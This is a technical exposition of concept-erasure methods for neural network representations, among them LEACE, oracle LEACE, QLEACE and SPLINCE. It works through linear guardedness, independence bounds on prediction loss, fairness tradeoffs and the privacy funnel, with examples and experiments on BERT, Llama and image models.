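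The derivation has two steps. First, R depends only on X, so replacing Z with its average at each value of X does not change the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r(X),Z)=\operatorname{Cov}(r(X),f(X)).$$

Linear guardedness therefore requires r(X) to be uncorrelated with f(X). Second, the closest such vector to X is what remains after a least-squares regression of X on f(X), with the overall average added back. Since that remainder is itself a function of X, the eraser can compute it without knowing the label:

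$$r(x)=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ff}^{+}\,\big(f(x)-\mathbb E[Z]\big).$$

Here Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X), and the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. For a binary concept with P(Z = 1) = p, the formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-\frac{p(1-p)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}\,\big(f(x)-p\big)\,a .$$

Each vector moves along a, as it does under LEACE, but by an amount proportional to the evidence it gives about gender. A vector that leaves the odds of gender unchanged does not move. If f is linear in x, the formula gives ordinary LEACE, so replacing the true probability with its best linear estimate also gives LEACE.

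On the four points, f is 0 for the men (1 and 2) and 1 for the women (3 and 4), so free-form LEACE adds 1 to the men's values and subtracts 1 from the women's. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 3, 2 and 3. This edit is smaller than LEACE's and keeps one bit of information: whether the original number was odd or even. But it also makes R fully independent of gender, which linear guardedness does not require. A bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) implies that no independent representation could keep more than one bit here.

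The smallest edit therefore does not keep the most information. A slightly larger edit keeps both bits by moving 1 to 1.9 and 2 to 3.1 while leaving the women's new values at 2 and 3. Both groups still average 2.5, all four values are distinct, and the mean squared edit rises only from 1 to 1.005.

| Eraser | 1, 2, 3, 4 become | Mean squared edit | Bits kept | Lowest loss on the word, any head | Lowest loss on the word, linear head |
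|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.549 |
| Relabelling | −1, 1, −2, 2 | 8.5 | 2 | 0.469 | 1 |
| LEACE | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-form LEACE | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-form LEACE, men's values adjusted | 1.9, 3.1, 2, 3 | 1.005 | 2 | 0.469 | 1 |

When the groups overlap, free-form LEACE usually removes only part of the concept. For the two normal groups with averages 1 and −1, the formula gives r(x) = x − 1.82 tanh(x). This maps −1.70, 0 and 1.70 all to zero, so it loses some information, while LEACE maps every x to the same value and loses all of it.

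EleutherAI describes estimating f as a non-trivial problem, especially in high dimensions, and suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to do it. The averages can come out equal even if the estimate is imperfect. For a binary concept, it is enough that the estimate is calibrated, meaning, for example, that of the texts it gives a 70% probability of being by a woman, 70% really are. A poorly calibrated estimate can leave the averages unequal, and then even a linear probe can find the concept.

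### Erasers that use the label can add information

If an eraser computes R from X alone, the data-processing inequality guarantees that R contains no more information about the concept than X does. The inequality doesn't apply to oracle LEACE, which also uses the concept label to shift each group's mean to the overall mean. If the groups are normal with equal covariance, these shifts make their distributions identical, so R is independent of the concept.

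With other distributions, the shifts can reveal the label. Suppose X is 1 for three quarters of women and one quarter of men, and 0 for everyone else. The group averages are 3/4 and 1/4, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 1/4 from every woman's value and adds 1/4 to every man's. Women's values become −1/4 or 3/4, and men's become 1/4 or 5/4. Both groups now average 1/2, so R is linearly guarded, but no woman shares a value with any man. R therefore contains the full bit of information about gender, up from 0.19 bits in X.

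The edit can even improve prediction. For the two-word target, the lowest achievable loss is 0.88 bits with X and 0.47 with R, because the edited value now gives the head the writer's gender. The excess loss is about −0.41 bits, which no function of X alone could achieve.

In its post on Oracle LEACE, EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on the edited vectors. Networks trained from scratch on these vectors in its preliminary experiments often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data, an effect it calls backfiring.

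Quirke and Belrose (2025) documented backfiring in more detail in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They studied QLEACE, a related eraser that applies a different affine transformation to each category so that the categories' covariances match as well as their averages. The concept they erased was the object shown in a small photograph, and they trained networks to recognise it from the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size, so a lower score means easier learning.

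On normalised CIFAR-10 images, a simple feedforward network scored 7.14 on the originals, 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image-recognition network, the scores were 5.09, 5.20 and 1.67. QLEACE therefore made the concept harder for the feedforward network to learn but much easier for ConvNeXt V2. The modern networks' loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply to below their loss on unedited images.

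Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the limited range of pixel values. All the original images lie inside the same box, whose sides run from the lowest to the highest possible brightness. Transforming each category differently turns the box into a different slanted shape for each, and a sufficiently expressive network may learn to recognise these shapes. Backfiring also occurred in feedforward networks with two or three layers on another dataset, CIFARNet, so it does not require a modern architecture.

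EleutherAI suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful for editing a frozen model, which cannot learn the traces that the edit leaves.

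## Why the cost of linear guardedness depends on the prediction head

A linearly guarded representation can keep all its information about the target, but a linear prediction head can use only the information available in weighted sums of the coordinates. Language models and most classifiers built on frozen vectors end in a linear head followed by a softmax. Linear guardedness can therefore make these heads predict worse even when the excess loss for an unrestricted predictor is zero.

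### Linear heads under squared error

Suppose the target Y is a number, such as the length of the writer's next sentence, and the head predicts it as h(R) = v·R + b. If R is linearly guarded, its average is the same in every category, and so is the head's average output. If women and men differ in their average sentence length, the head's average prediction must therefore differ from the true average for at least one group.

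The best possible predictor under squared error is g(X) = E[Y | X]. Since h(R) is a function of X, the head's loss exceeds that of g by the average of (g(X) − h(R))². Within each category, the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

$$\mathbb E\big[(g(X)-h(R))^2\big]\ \ge\ \sum_i P(Z=i)\,\big(\mathbb E[g(X)\mid Z=i]-m\big)^2 .$$

Now assume that X already conveys everything the concept reveals about Y, as it does when X determines Z. The average of g(X) in category i is then E[Y | Z = i]. The right-hand side is smallest when m is the overall average of Y, which gives

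$$\mathbb E\big[(g(X)-h(R))^2\big]\ \ge\ \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid Z]\big).$$

Without the assumption, the bound is the variance of the category averages of g(X).

For example, suppose women's sentences average 24 words and men's 20, and half the writers are women. The variance of these two averages is 4. Suppose the topic adds or subtracts 3 words, equally often in both groups, and that influences absent from X contribute a variance of 25. A predictor that uses gender and topic has a squared error of 25. If R has a coordinate for the topic, a linear head on R can reach an error of 29, which equals the bound. If the head cannot use the topic either, its error is 38.

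If R were independent of the concept, the bound would hold for every head, because any function of R would have the same average in each category. With linear guardedness alone, the bound can fail for a nonlinear head, as in the example of the four relabelled points.

Part of the gap may predate the edit, since a linear head may have been unable to use all the gender information in X. For a binary concept, an exact formula isolates the damage from the edit. It applies to LEACE, SAL and any other affine eraser that deletes only the direction a between the group averages. Such an eraser leaves a refitted head with the scores v·X for which v·a = 0. With w = Σ⁻¹a, the weights of the least-squares gender probe, v·a equals the covariance of v·X with the probe's score s = w·X. The head can therefore still use every linear score that is uncorrelated with s, and no others. Its squared error rises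 by what s explained:

$$\text{increase}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(s)} .$$

A target that is uncorrelated with the gender probe's score costs a refitted linear head nothing.

### Softmax heads

A softmax head computes one score per token, called a logit, as a linear function of R. If the last layer's vectors are linearly guarded against gender, every token has the same average logit in women's texts as in men's. The average probabilities can still differ, because the softmax is not linear.

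Suppose the target depends on X only through the concept, so that among texts by women, for example, the vector gives no further information about the next token. Then R linearly guards the token as well as the concept, as with the two-word target on the four relabelled points, and the softmax head cannot do better than predicting the overall frequencies of the tokens. If women choose among three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and men with 10%, 30% and 60%, a predictor given the writer's gender has a loss of 1.30 bits, while the softmax head cannot get below 1.58 bits.

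No equally simple formula covers the general case, and the variance bound has no counterpart for log loss. To see why, suppose X is a single number, the log-odds (in natural logarithms) that the writer will use the first of two words. X is 3 for 95% of women and −57 for the other 5%, and the signs are reversed for men. X averages zero in both groups, so it is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Yet women choose the first word about 90% of the time and men about 10%.

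A softmax head can use X directly as its log-odds and predict as well as any predictor could, so it loses nothing to guardedness. In the earlier two-word example, with the same 90–10 split, a linear head lost all 0.53 bits. The cost therefore depends on how the vectors vary within each group as well as on the relation between concept and target. For an affine eraser and a refitted softmax head, it can range from zero to all the usable information the head had about the target.

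### What a head's answers can reveal

If a prediction head can use the information that remains after linear erasure, its predictions may also reveal the concept. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues examined the common assumption that a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors cannot detect the concept.

When a concept is binary and the head chooses between two answers, the head's answer reveals no more about the concept than the best threshold rule could find in the representation R directly. "Linear Guardedness and Its Implications" proves a version of this. The head is itself a threshold rule: it gives one answer if a weighted sum of R's coordinates exceeds some value, and the other if not. Someone who sees only the answer and wants to guess the writer's gender, for example, can follow the answer, reverse it or ignore it, and each option is another threshold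 rule on R.

Suppose half the people are women and no threshold rule identifies gender with more than 52% accuracy. If a prediction head chooses between "surgeon" and "nurse", the share of men it labels surgeons can be at most 4 percentage points higher than the share of women, even if nearly all the surgeons in the data are men.

Equal averages are not enough for this guarantee. In the log-odds example, the sign of X identifies the gender of 95% of writers, and a head that picks the more likely word reveals just as much. Linear guardedness does not limit accuracy, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to measure the accuracy of threshold rules separately.

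The guarantee fails when there are more than two classes. Ravfogel and colleagues use the arrangement described earlier, with women's vectors in one pair of opposite quadrants and men's in the other. They give a four-class softmax head the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number. The head assigns nearly all its probability to the class for the quadrant that contains the vector. A second classifier given only the chosen class can recover gender perfectly by assigning the first and third classes to women. This is possible because choosing the largest logit is a nonlinear step, even though a linear probe cannot recover any gender information from the logits themselves.

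With the same arrangement, linear guardedness may not make a language model's predictions any worse. If each quadrant leads to a different next token, the softmax head predicts the token almost perfectly from linearly guarded vectors, even though the writer's gender can be inferred from the token with certainty.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on BERT's vectors for biographies, after using RLACE to hide gender from linear probes. Across 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart leaked little about gender on average. The team then trained a softmax layer with arbitrary labels, jointly with a second classifier that predicted gender from the chosen label. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. The softmax layer was trained only to reveal gender, so the experiment shows how much such a head can leak, and one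 trained on professions may leak far less. The guarantee for two-answer classifiers does not cover a language model's head, which chooses among many thousands of tokens.

### Why a middle layer is different

The prediction head is the part of the network that comes after the edit. It is only a linear map and a softmax if the edit is to the last layer, but it contains many nonlinear steps if the edit is to a middle layer.

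Two ordinary ReLU units can undo the relabelling of the four points to −1, 1, −2 and 2. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) is the absolute value of r. A linear head that receives this sum can distinguish women from men and so predict the two-word target as well as is possible from X.

Whether a real network recovers the concept in this way depends on its later weights. If training continues after the edit, it favors weights that recover whatever helps prediction. A frozen network's weights were fitted to unedited vectors, so it recovers the concept only if its later layers already compute a suitable function. For example, those layers might contain units that respond to large values of either sign. Such units would respond to a difference in spread between women's and men's vectors, which LEACE does not remove.

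*LEACE* claims that guarding a concept prevents a model from using it only if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are not expressive enough when many nonlinear layers follow. Erasing the concept at every layer, as in the LLaMA experiment, removes it again wherever a nonlinear step has made it linearly readable. It also leaves the last layer's vectors linearly guarded, so the results for linear and softmax heads apply to them and give a lower bound on the loss. There is no such bound when only a single middle layer is edited.

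Even the last layer can include a nonlinear step, because many language models rescale each final vector to a standard length before it reaches the head. The log-odds example has only one coordinate, so rescaling keeps only its sign. The group averages, which were both zero before rescaling, become 0.9 for women and −0.9 for men, so a linear head can use gender again. An eraser meant to guard the head's input therefore has to be applied after the rescaling.

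### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the target

Affine erasers that delete the same directions can still differ in where they put the vectors, which makes no difference to a linear head refitted without a penalty on its weights but does affect frozen and penalised heads. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom to protect the target. Their eraser, SPLINCE, multiplies the centred vectors by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

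$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}.$$

SPLINCE chooses a matrix that makes the edited vectors linearly guarded and leaves their covariance with the target unchanged. Among the matrices that do both, it uses the one with the smallest mean squared edit. Like LEACE, it whitens the vectors, projects them and reverses the whitening. LEACE's projection in whitened space is orthogonal, while SPLINCE projects along the concept's directions onto a subspace that contains the target's directions. If the concept's and target's directions are perpendicular after whitening, the two methods are the same.

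SPLINCE has a solution if the concept's covariance with X and the target's covariance with X share no direction, since P would have to send a shared direction both to zero and to itself. For a binary target and a binary concept such as gender, this means that the difference between the average vectors of the two target classes must not be parallel to the difference between the average vectors for women and men. The two differences are parallel when the target depends on X only through gender, so SPLINCE has no solution in the case where a softmax head falls back to base rates.

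The two-dimensional example used earlier to compare INLP with LEACE shows what the second condition does. Let the target be Y = (x₁ + x₂)/2, whose covariance with (x₁, x₂) is (2, 1). The three erasers below each replace x₁ with a different multiple of x₂. The frozen head computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, so it had no error before the edit.

| Eraser | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Covariance with Y | Frozen head's output | Squared error, frozen | Squared error, refitted |
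|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) | 0.5x₂ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (1, 1) | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SPLINCE | (2x₂, x₂) | (2, 1) | 1.5x₂ | 0.75 | 0.5 |

SPLINCE restores the lost covariance by amplifying what remains, and in this example it overshoots. More generally, if a frozen linear head was the best one for X under squared error, SPLINCE can never beat LEACE on data like those used to fit the head. The head's errors are uncorrelated with X, so any affine edit raises its loss by exactly the mean squared change in its output, and LEACE minimizes that change for every linear score. SPLINCE can do better only with a different loss, a penalty on the weights, a head that was not optimal for the task, or a change in the data. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE.

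The second condition fixes both the size and the direction of the covariance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size would be a weaker requirement in general. It would not be enough to keep the covariance between a frozen head's output and the target unchanged, because that covariance also depends on the direction.

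The case for SPLINCE is clearer when the head is refitted with a penalty. Under a heavy penalty on squared weights, a linear head's weights are roughly proportional to the covariance between its input and the target. An eraser that shrinks this covariance therefore weakens the head's predictions, even though larger weights could in principle compensate.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies labelled "professor" or "not professor". They varied the link between gender and profession in the training data, up to the point where 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. At that strongest link, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%. They then refitted a penalised logistic regression and tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. As the link in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE's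 lead over LEACE and SAL grew, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that was predicted least accurately. SPLINCE also did better at detecting toxic comments when the concept removed was the comment's language. On the biographies, the differences between erasers vanished when the penalty was very small, as expected from the theory.

Protecting task information matters less when the concept is more weakly linked to the label. On the full set of biographies, covering 28 professions, a frozen head's accuracy was 81.3% before erasure, 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after LEACE or SPLINCE. Refitting the head brought accuracy to between 81.5% and 81.6% for all three methods, even with a penalty.

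Refitting the head of a language model is often impractical. Holstege and colleagues edited the final vectors of three frozen Llama models, after the rescaling step. The prompts began with a profession, as in "the plumber wanted that", and the team measured the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The team aimed to erase the stereotype score and keep the factual score. The table gives the factor by which each one-point increase in a score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

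| Model | Score | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

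All three erasers nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE left the strongest effect of factual gender. In both Llama 2 models, however, SPLINCE made that effect much stronger than in the unedited model, while LEACE kept it closer to the original. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor for factual gender rose to 78 with SPLINCE and 26 with LEACE. The amplification is also visible in photographs. When the researchers erased smiling from the pixels and protected the presence of glasses, SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

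Holstege and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which of two professions a pronoun referred to, using sentences that either matched or contradicted gender stereotypes. When applied to the last layer, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy with SPLINCE fell as they edited more layers. They suspect this happened because SPLINCE has to preserve a separate covariance for each of the 40 possible professions. They also propose preserving the directions that the network uses at a middle layer, which may differ from those that covary with the target.

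## The least loss that independence forces

Linear guardedness can leave an unrestricted head's loss unchanged, because R may still contain the concept in a nonlinear form. Statistical independence rules this out, so a target that depends on the concept may become harder for any head to predict. A short derivation gives a lower bound on the increase in log loss, and a result from research on fair prediction gives the exact minimum for squared error.

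### Deriving the bound

The derivation uses conditional mutual information. I(Z;Y|X) is the average number of bits that Z adds about Y for someone who already knows X. The chain rule splits the information that X and Z together hold about Y into what X reveals and what Z then adds:

$$I(X,Z;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

The eraser computes R from X, possibly with some random noise, so R adds nothing to what X reveals about Y or Z. Therefore

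$$\begin{aligned}
I(X;Y)&=I(X,Z;Y)-I(Z;Y\mid X) &&\text{(chain rule)}\\
&\ge I(R,Z;Y)-I(Z;Y\mid X) &&\text{(R comes from X)}\\
&=I(R;Y)+I(Z;Y\mid R)-I(Z;Y\mid X) &&\text{(chain rule)}\\
&\ge I(R;Y)+I(Z;Y)-I(R;Z)-I(Z;Y\mid X).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because R and Y together reveal I(R;Z) + I(Z;Y|R) bits about Z, which cannot be less than the I(Z;Y) bits that Y reveals alone. Subtracting I(R;Y) from both ends gives

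$$\text{excess loss}\ \ge\ I(Z;Y)-I(Z;Y\mid X)-I(R;Z).$$

The right-hand side is the information the concept gives about the target, minus two terms. The first is the information about the target that the concept would add to X, which an eraser cannot destroy because X never had it. The second is the leakage, which a head can still use.

If X determines Z, then Z adds no information beyond X. If R is also independent of Z, there is no leakage, and the excess loss is at least I(Z;Y). This minimum is 0.53 bits in the two-word example, where women and men choose between two words in opposite 90–10 proportions. It would be 0.40 bits if X identified the gender of only 94% of writers.

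The floor holds for every head, because no head on R can have a loss below H(Y|R). But it bounds the increase from the lowest loss achievable with X, so the loss of a model that made poor use of the concept before the edit may rise by less than I(Z;Y).

The same inequality gives no positive lower bound on excess loss for linear guardedness alone. A linearly guarded R can contain up to H(Z) bits about Z, and H(Z) is at least I(Z;Y), so the right-hand side can be zero or negative. For the four relabelled points it is 0.53 − 1 = −0.47 bits, and the true excess loss is zero.

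The inequality also implies that an eraser with zero excess loss must leak at least I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y|X). Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that when X determines both the target and the concept, the least leakage at zero excess loss is exactly I(Z;Y). An eraser achieves this by setting R equal to Y.

Each inequality in the derivation discards a quantity that is never negative. Putting both back turns the bound into an equation. When X determines Z and R is independent of Z,

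$$\text{excess loss}=I(Z;Y)+I(X;Y\mid R,Z)+I(R;Z\mid Y).$$

I(X;Y|R,Z) is the information about the target that X contains but R and the concept together do not. It is positive when the eraser has deleted useful details besides the concept. I(R;Z|Y) is positive when R is independent of the concept but gives information about it once the target is known.

### Testing the bound on small examples

Suppose half the writers are women, and both women and men send half their letters to friends and half to employers. Women open letters to friends with "Hi" and letters to employers with "Dear", and men do the opposite. The greeting Y is then the exclusive or (XOR) of gender Z and the recipient, where the recipient is a fair bit independent of Z. X contains both gender and recipient.

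Gender alone gives no information about the greeting, so I(Z;Y) is zero, and so is the least possible loss. An eraser can achieve this by storing only the upcoming greeting, because R = Y is independent of gender and predicts the greeting perfectly. Deleting gender and keeping the recipient also makes R independent of gender, but it loses 1 bit of information about the greeting, because the recipient alone gives no information about it either. This bit is the I(R;Z|Y) term in the equation, since the recipient and the greeting together determine the writer's gender.

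The eraser that loses the least information therefore depends on the target, and it may have to combine the concept with other information before discarding it. A single R may not achieve the minimum loss for several targets at once. For example, the minimum loss is zero for predicting either the greeting or the recipient separately. But the two together reveal gender, so if a model must predict both, any R independent of gender loses at least 1 bit across the pair.

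Another example is a text that repeats one random bit 100 times, with that bit as the concept. The first token has a loss of 1 bit with or without erasure, because X does not yet contain any information about the bit. In the bound, I(Z;Y) and I(Z;Y|X) are both 1 at this position and cancel. From the second token on, X determines the bit and the bit determines the next token, so independence adds 1 bit of loss at each of the remaining 99 positions. This adds up to 99 bits, although the concept contains only 1 bit of information.

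For a single prediction, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Z), the entropy of the concept. The total over many tokens can exceed H(Z), because a model that isn't allowed to store the concept has to predict every token without it. This calculation assumes that everything available to the prediction head is independent of the concept. In a transformer, later layers combine vectors from several positions, so erasing the concept from each vector separately may not be enough. Two vectors can jointly reveal what neither reveals alone, as the recipient and the greeting do.

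At the other extreme, suppose a concept is worth 1 bit on one token in 1,000 and nothing on the others. The floor is then 0.001 bits per token on average. In the *LEACE* experiment, LLaMA 7B had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte before erasure, or about 2.8 bits per token if tokens average four bytes. An increase of 0.001 would be hard to see in that average, even though the loss on the affected tokens rises by 1 bit.

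### Why a binary target usually costs more

The XOR example reached its floor because the target was unrelated to the concept. When a binary target depends on the concept, an eraser can reach the floor only if X holds no information about the target beyond what the concept provides.

To see why, suppose X determines Z, R is independent of Z, and the excess loss is exactly I(Z;Y). The equation above then requires I(R;Z|Y) to be zero. Among texts with the same next word, for example, R must have the same distribution for women and men. Writing the two words as 0 and 1, the probability of any value r within category z is

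$$P(r\mid Z=z)=P(r\mid Y=0)+P(Y=1\mid Z=z)\,\big[P(r\mid Y=1)-P(r\mid Y=0)\big].$$

Since R is independent of Z, the left-hand side is the same for every z. But P(Y=1|Z=z) differs between categories, because the target depends on the concept. The difference in square brackets must therefore be zero for every r, so R is independent of the target.

An eraser that reaches the lower bound deletes all the information X carries about the target Y, so its excess loss is I(X;Y). This equals I(Z;Y) only if X adds no information about Y beyond what the concept Z provides.

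With more than two target values, an eraser can lose only the minimum that independence forces and still keep useful information. Suppose gender and an independent fair bit together determine which of four tokens comes next. Keeping only the fair bit loses exactly I(Z;Y), which is 1 bit, and still narrows the four tokens down to two.

Zhao and colleagues found the exact minimum when the target and the concept are both binary and X determines both. If Δ is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of Y = 1, the least excess loss under independence is

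$$\Delta\cdot H(Z).$$

Suppose women and men still choose between two words in opposite 90–10 proportions, but X now contains the word that each writer will choose as well as the writer's gender. Δ is 0.8 and H(Z) is 1 bit, so independence costs 0.8 bits, compared with a floor of 0.53. An eraser with three outputs achieves this minimum:

| Output | Share of women | Share of men | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
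| A | 10% | 10% | the first |
| B | 10% | 10% | the second |
| C | 80% | 80% | the first for women, the second for men |

The eraser gives B to every woman who will choose the second word. Of the women who will choose the first, it gives A to one in nine, picked at random, and C to the rest. It follows the same rule for men, with the two words swapped and A and B swapped. Each output is as common among women as among men, so R is independent of gender. A and B each determine the next word, but C, which occurs 80% of the time, leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

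The least excess loss exceeds I(Z;Y) by a larger factor when the target depends only weakly on the concept. If women choose the first word 52% of the time and men 48%, I(Z;Y) is about 0.0012 bits, but the least excess loss is 0.04 bits, roughly 35 times as much. When X determines the target, a small mutual information between concept and target can greatly underestimate the loss.

The minimum loss is smaller when one group is rare, because the factor H(Z) is smaller. If 10% of writers are women and the 90–10 proportions stay the same, the minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.38 bits. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a predictor can then satisfy independence by making more of its errors on the smaller group.

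They also claim in a footnote that any learning algorithm incurs an additional loss of Δ·H(Z), even if X does not determine the target. That is too strong if "additional" means excess loss. In the original two-word example, X contains the writer's gender but not the word, and an eraser that deletes everything raises the loss by only 0.53 bits.

An eraser that leaks some information about the concept can have a lower loss than one that leaks none. One way to build such an eraser is to pick one of two methods at random for each text and record the choice in R. Its leakage and loss are then averages of the two methods' values. In the 0.8-bit example, using R = Y half the time and the three-output eraser otherwise gives a leakage of 0.27 bits and an excess loss of 0.4 bits.

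Zhao and colleagues turn this into a test for erasers in their binary setting. The test adds two ratios, the leakage divided by I(Z;Y) and the loss divided by Δ·H(Z). If the sum is above 1, some other eraser could reduce the leakage or the loss without increasing the other. An eraser that outputs a constant fails this test in the 0.8-bit example because its ratios sum to 0 + 1/0.8 = 1.25.

### The effect on error rates

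Independence also limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound for any classifier with two answers whose answer is independent of a binary concept:

$$\text{error}_{\text{women}}+\text{error}_{\text{men}}\ \ge\ \big|P(Y=1\mid\text{women})-P(Y=1\mid\text{men})\big|.$$

The proof compares how often the classifier predicts 1 with how often the true label is 1. Within each group, these two rates can differ by at most the error rate, because a prediction differs from the true label only when the classifier makes a mistake. Independence makes the classifier predict 1 equally often in both groups. If the true rates are 80 percentage points apart, the distances from the classifier's rate to each of them add up to at least 80 points, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 80%. At least one group then has an error rate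 of 40% or more.

The three-output eraser reaches this bound. A head that predicts the first word whenever its input is C is right for every woman and wrong for 80% of men.

The bound gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If the group with the 80% error rate makes up only 10% of the population, the overall error rate is 8%. An average over everyone can therefore greatly understate the loss for a minority.

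If the classifier's answers are only nearly independent of the concept, the same proof gives a slightly weaker bound. If the rates at which it answers 1 for the two genders differ by 4 percentage points, the minimum error falls from 80% to 76%. For linear two-answer heads on linearly guarded vectors, the difference is no larger than this when no threshold rule identifies gender with more than 52% accuracy, so their minimum error is almost the same as under full independence. This minimum may not apply to nonlinear heads or heads with more than two answers.

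*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the argument to numerical targets, replacing the difference in rates with the difference between the groups' average targets. In the earlier sentence-length example, the groups averaged 24 and 20 words. If a predictor has the same average output for both groups, its mean absolute errors on the two groups must add up to at least 4 words, so the error is at least 2 words in one of them. This bound requires only equal average predictions, so it also holds for a linear head on linearly guarded vectors.

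### How much of the representation can survive

An engineer who does not know the target in advance may want to keep as much of X as possible. If R is independent of Z, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that

$$I(R;X)\ \le\ H(X\mid Z).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the vector that remains for someone who knows the concept. The proof takes one line. Because the eraser works from X alone, adding Z to X does not change what they reveal about R, so

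$$I(R;X)=I(R;X,Z)=I(R;Z)+I(R;X\mid Z)=I(R;X\mid Z)\le H(X\mid Z).$$

The paper assumes that the eraser has access only to X, that X, R and Z each take finitely many values, that no vector occurs in more than one category, and that there are more possible vectors than categories. The inequality does not need the last two conditions, but it is of no use for continuous vectors because their entropy is infinite.

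If no vector occurs in two categories, X determines Z, so H(X|Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). An R independent of Z then loses at least H(Z) bits of the information in X, which is why it could keep only one of the two bits in the four-point example.

An eraser reaches the bound exactly when R and Z together determine X. The paper achieves this by mapping each category's vectors one-to-one onto a common set of values, which works if the categories have the same list of probabilities. For example, if two categories each have three vectors with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, the eraser maps the two 50% vectors to one value, the two 30% vectors to another, and the two 20% vectors to a third. The paper calls such maps perfect erasure functions.

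It also states that the bound is out of reach when the lists differ, but this is true only of deterministic erasers. Suppose a woman's vector is a or b, equally often, while a man's is c a quarter of the time and d otherwise. The only deterministic erasers that make R independent of gender give all four vectors the same value, and so keep nothing. A randomised eraser can use three values:

| Vector | Value of R |
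|---|---|
| a | 1 or 2, equally often |
| b | 3 |
| c | 1 |
| d | 2 one third of the time, 3 two thirds of the time |

In both groups, R is 1 a quarter of the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 3 half the time, so it is independent of gender. Anyone who knows the writer's gender can recover the vector from R. For example, if R is 3, the vector must have been b for a woman and d for a man. R therefore keeps H(X|Z), about 0.91 bits. The same method of dividing probabilities into smaller pieces works for any finite lists.

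Simai and colleagues reach the same limit with a different argument. They note that an independent R keeps H(X|Z) − H(X|R,Z) of information, so keeping the most information means making X as easy as possible to reconstruct from R and Z. This is why their eraser trains a decoder that receives the concept label along with R. Their proof assumes that X is a one-to-one function of the concept and some other content that is independent of it. With finitely many vectors, this assumption again requires every category to have the same list of probabilities.

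Keeping the most information about X does not guarantee the lowest loss on a particular target. In the XOR example, H(X|Z) is 1 bit, and both erasers keep 1 bit of information about X. When the target is the greeting, the eraser that stores the greeting adds no loss, but the one that stores the recipient adds 1 bit.

If R and Z together determine X, R lacks at most the H(Z) bits needed to identify the concept, so the excess loss is at most H(Z) for every target. When the concept is binary and X determines it, an eraser of this kind increases the loss by between I(Z;Y) and 1 bit per prediction.

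### The privacy funnel

The H(X|Z) bound comes from research on privacy. Makhdoumi and colleagues introduced the underlying problem, the privacy funnel, in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014). The goal is to release as much as possible about X while revealing as little as possible about a related private variable. The information bottleneck has the opposite goal of compressing X while keeping what it reveals about a related variable.

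*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017), by Calmon and colleagues, gives the example of a person who shares her film ratings to get recommendations but wants to hide her political preference, which the ratings partly reveal. The paper proves that

$$I(R;Z)\ \ge\ I(R;X)-H(X\mid Z).$$

Setting the leakage I(R;Z) to zero in the inequality gives the limit on perfect erasure. More generally, each bit that an eraser keeps beyond H(X|Z) leaks at least one bit about the private variable. In the four-point example, an eraser that keeps 1.5 bits leaks at least 0.5.

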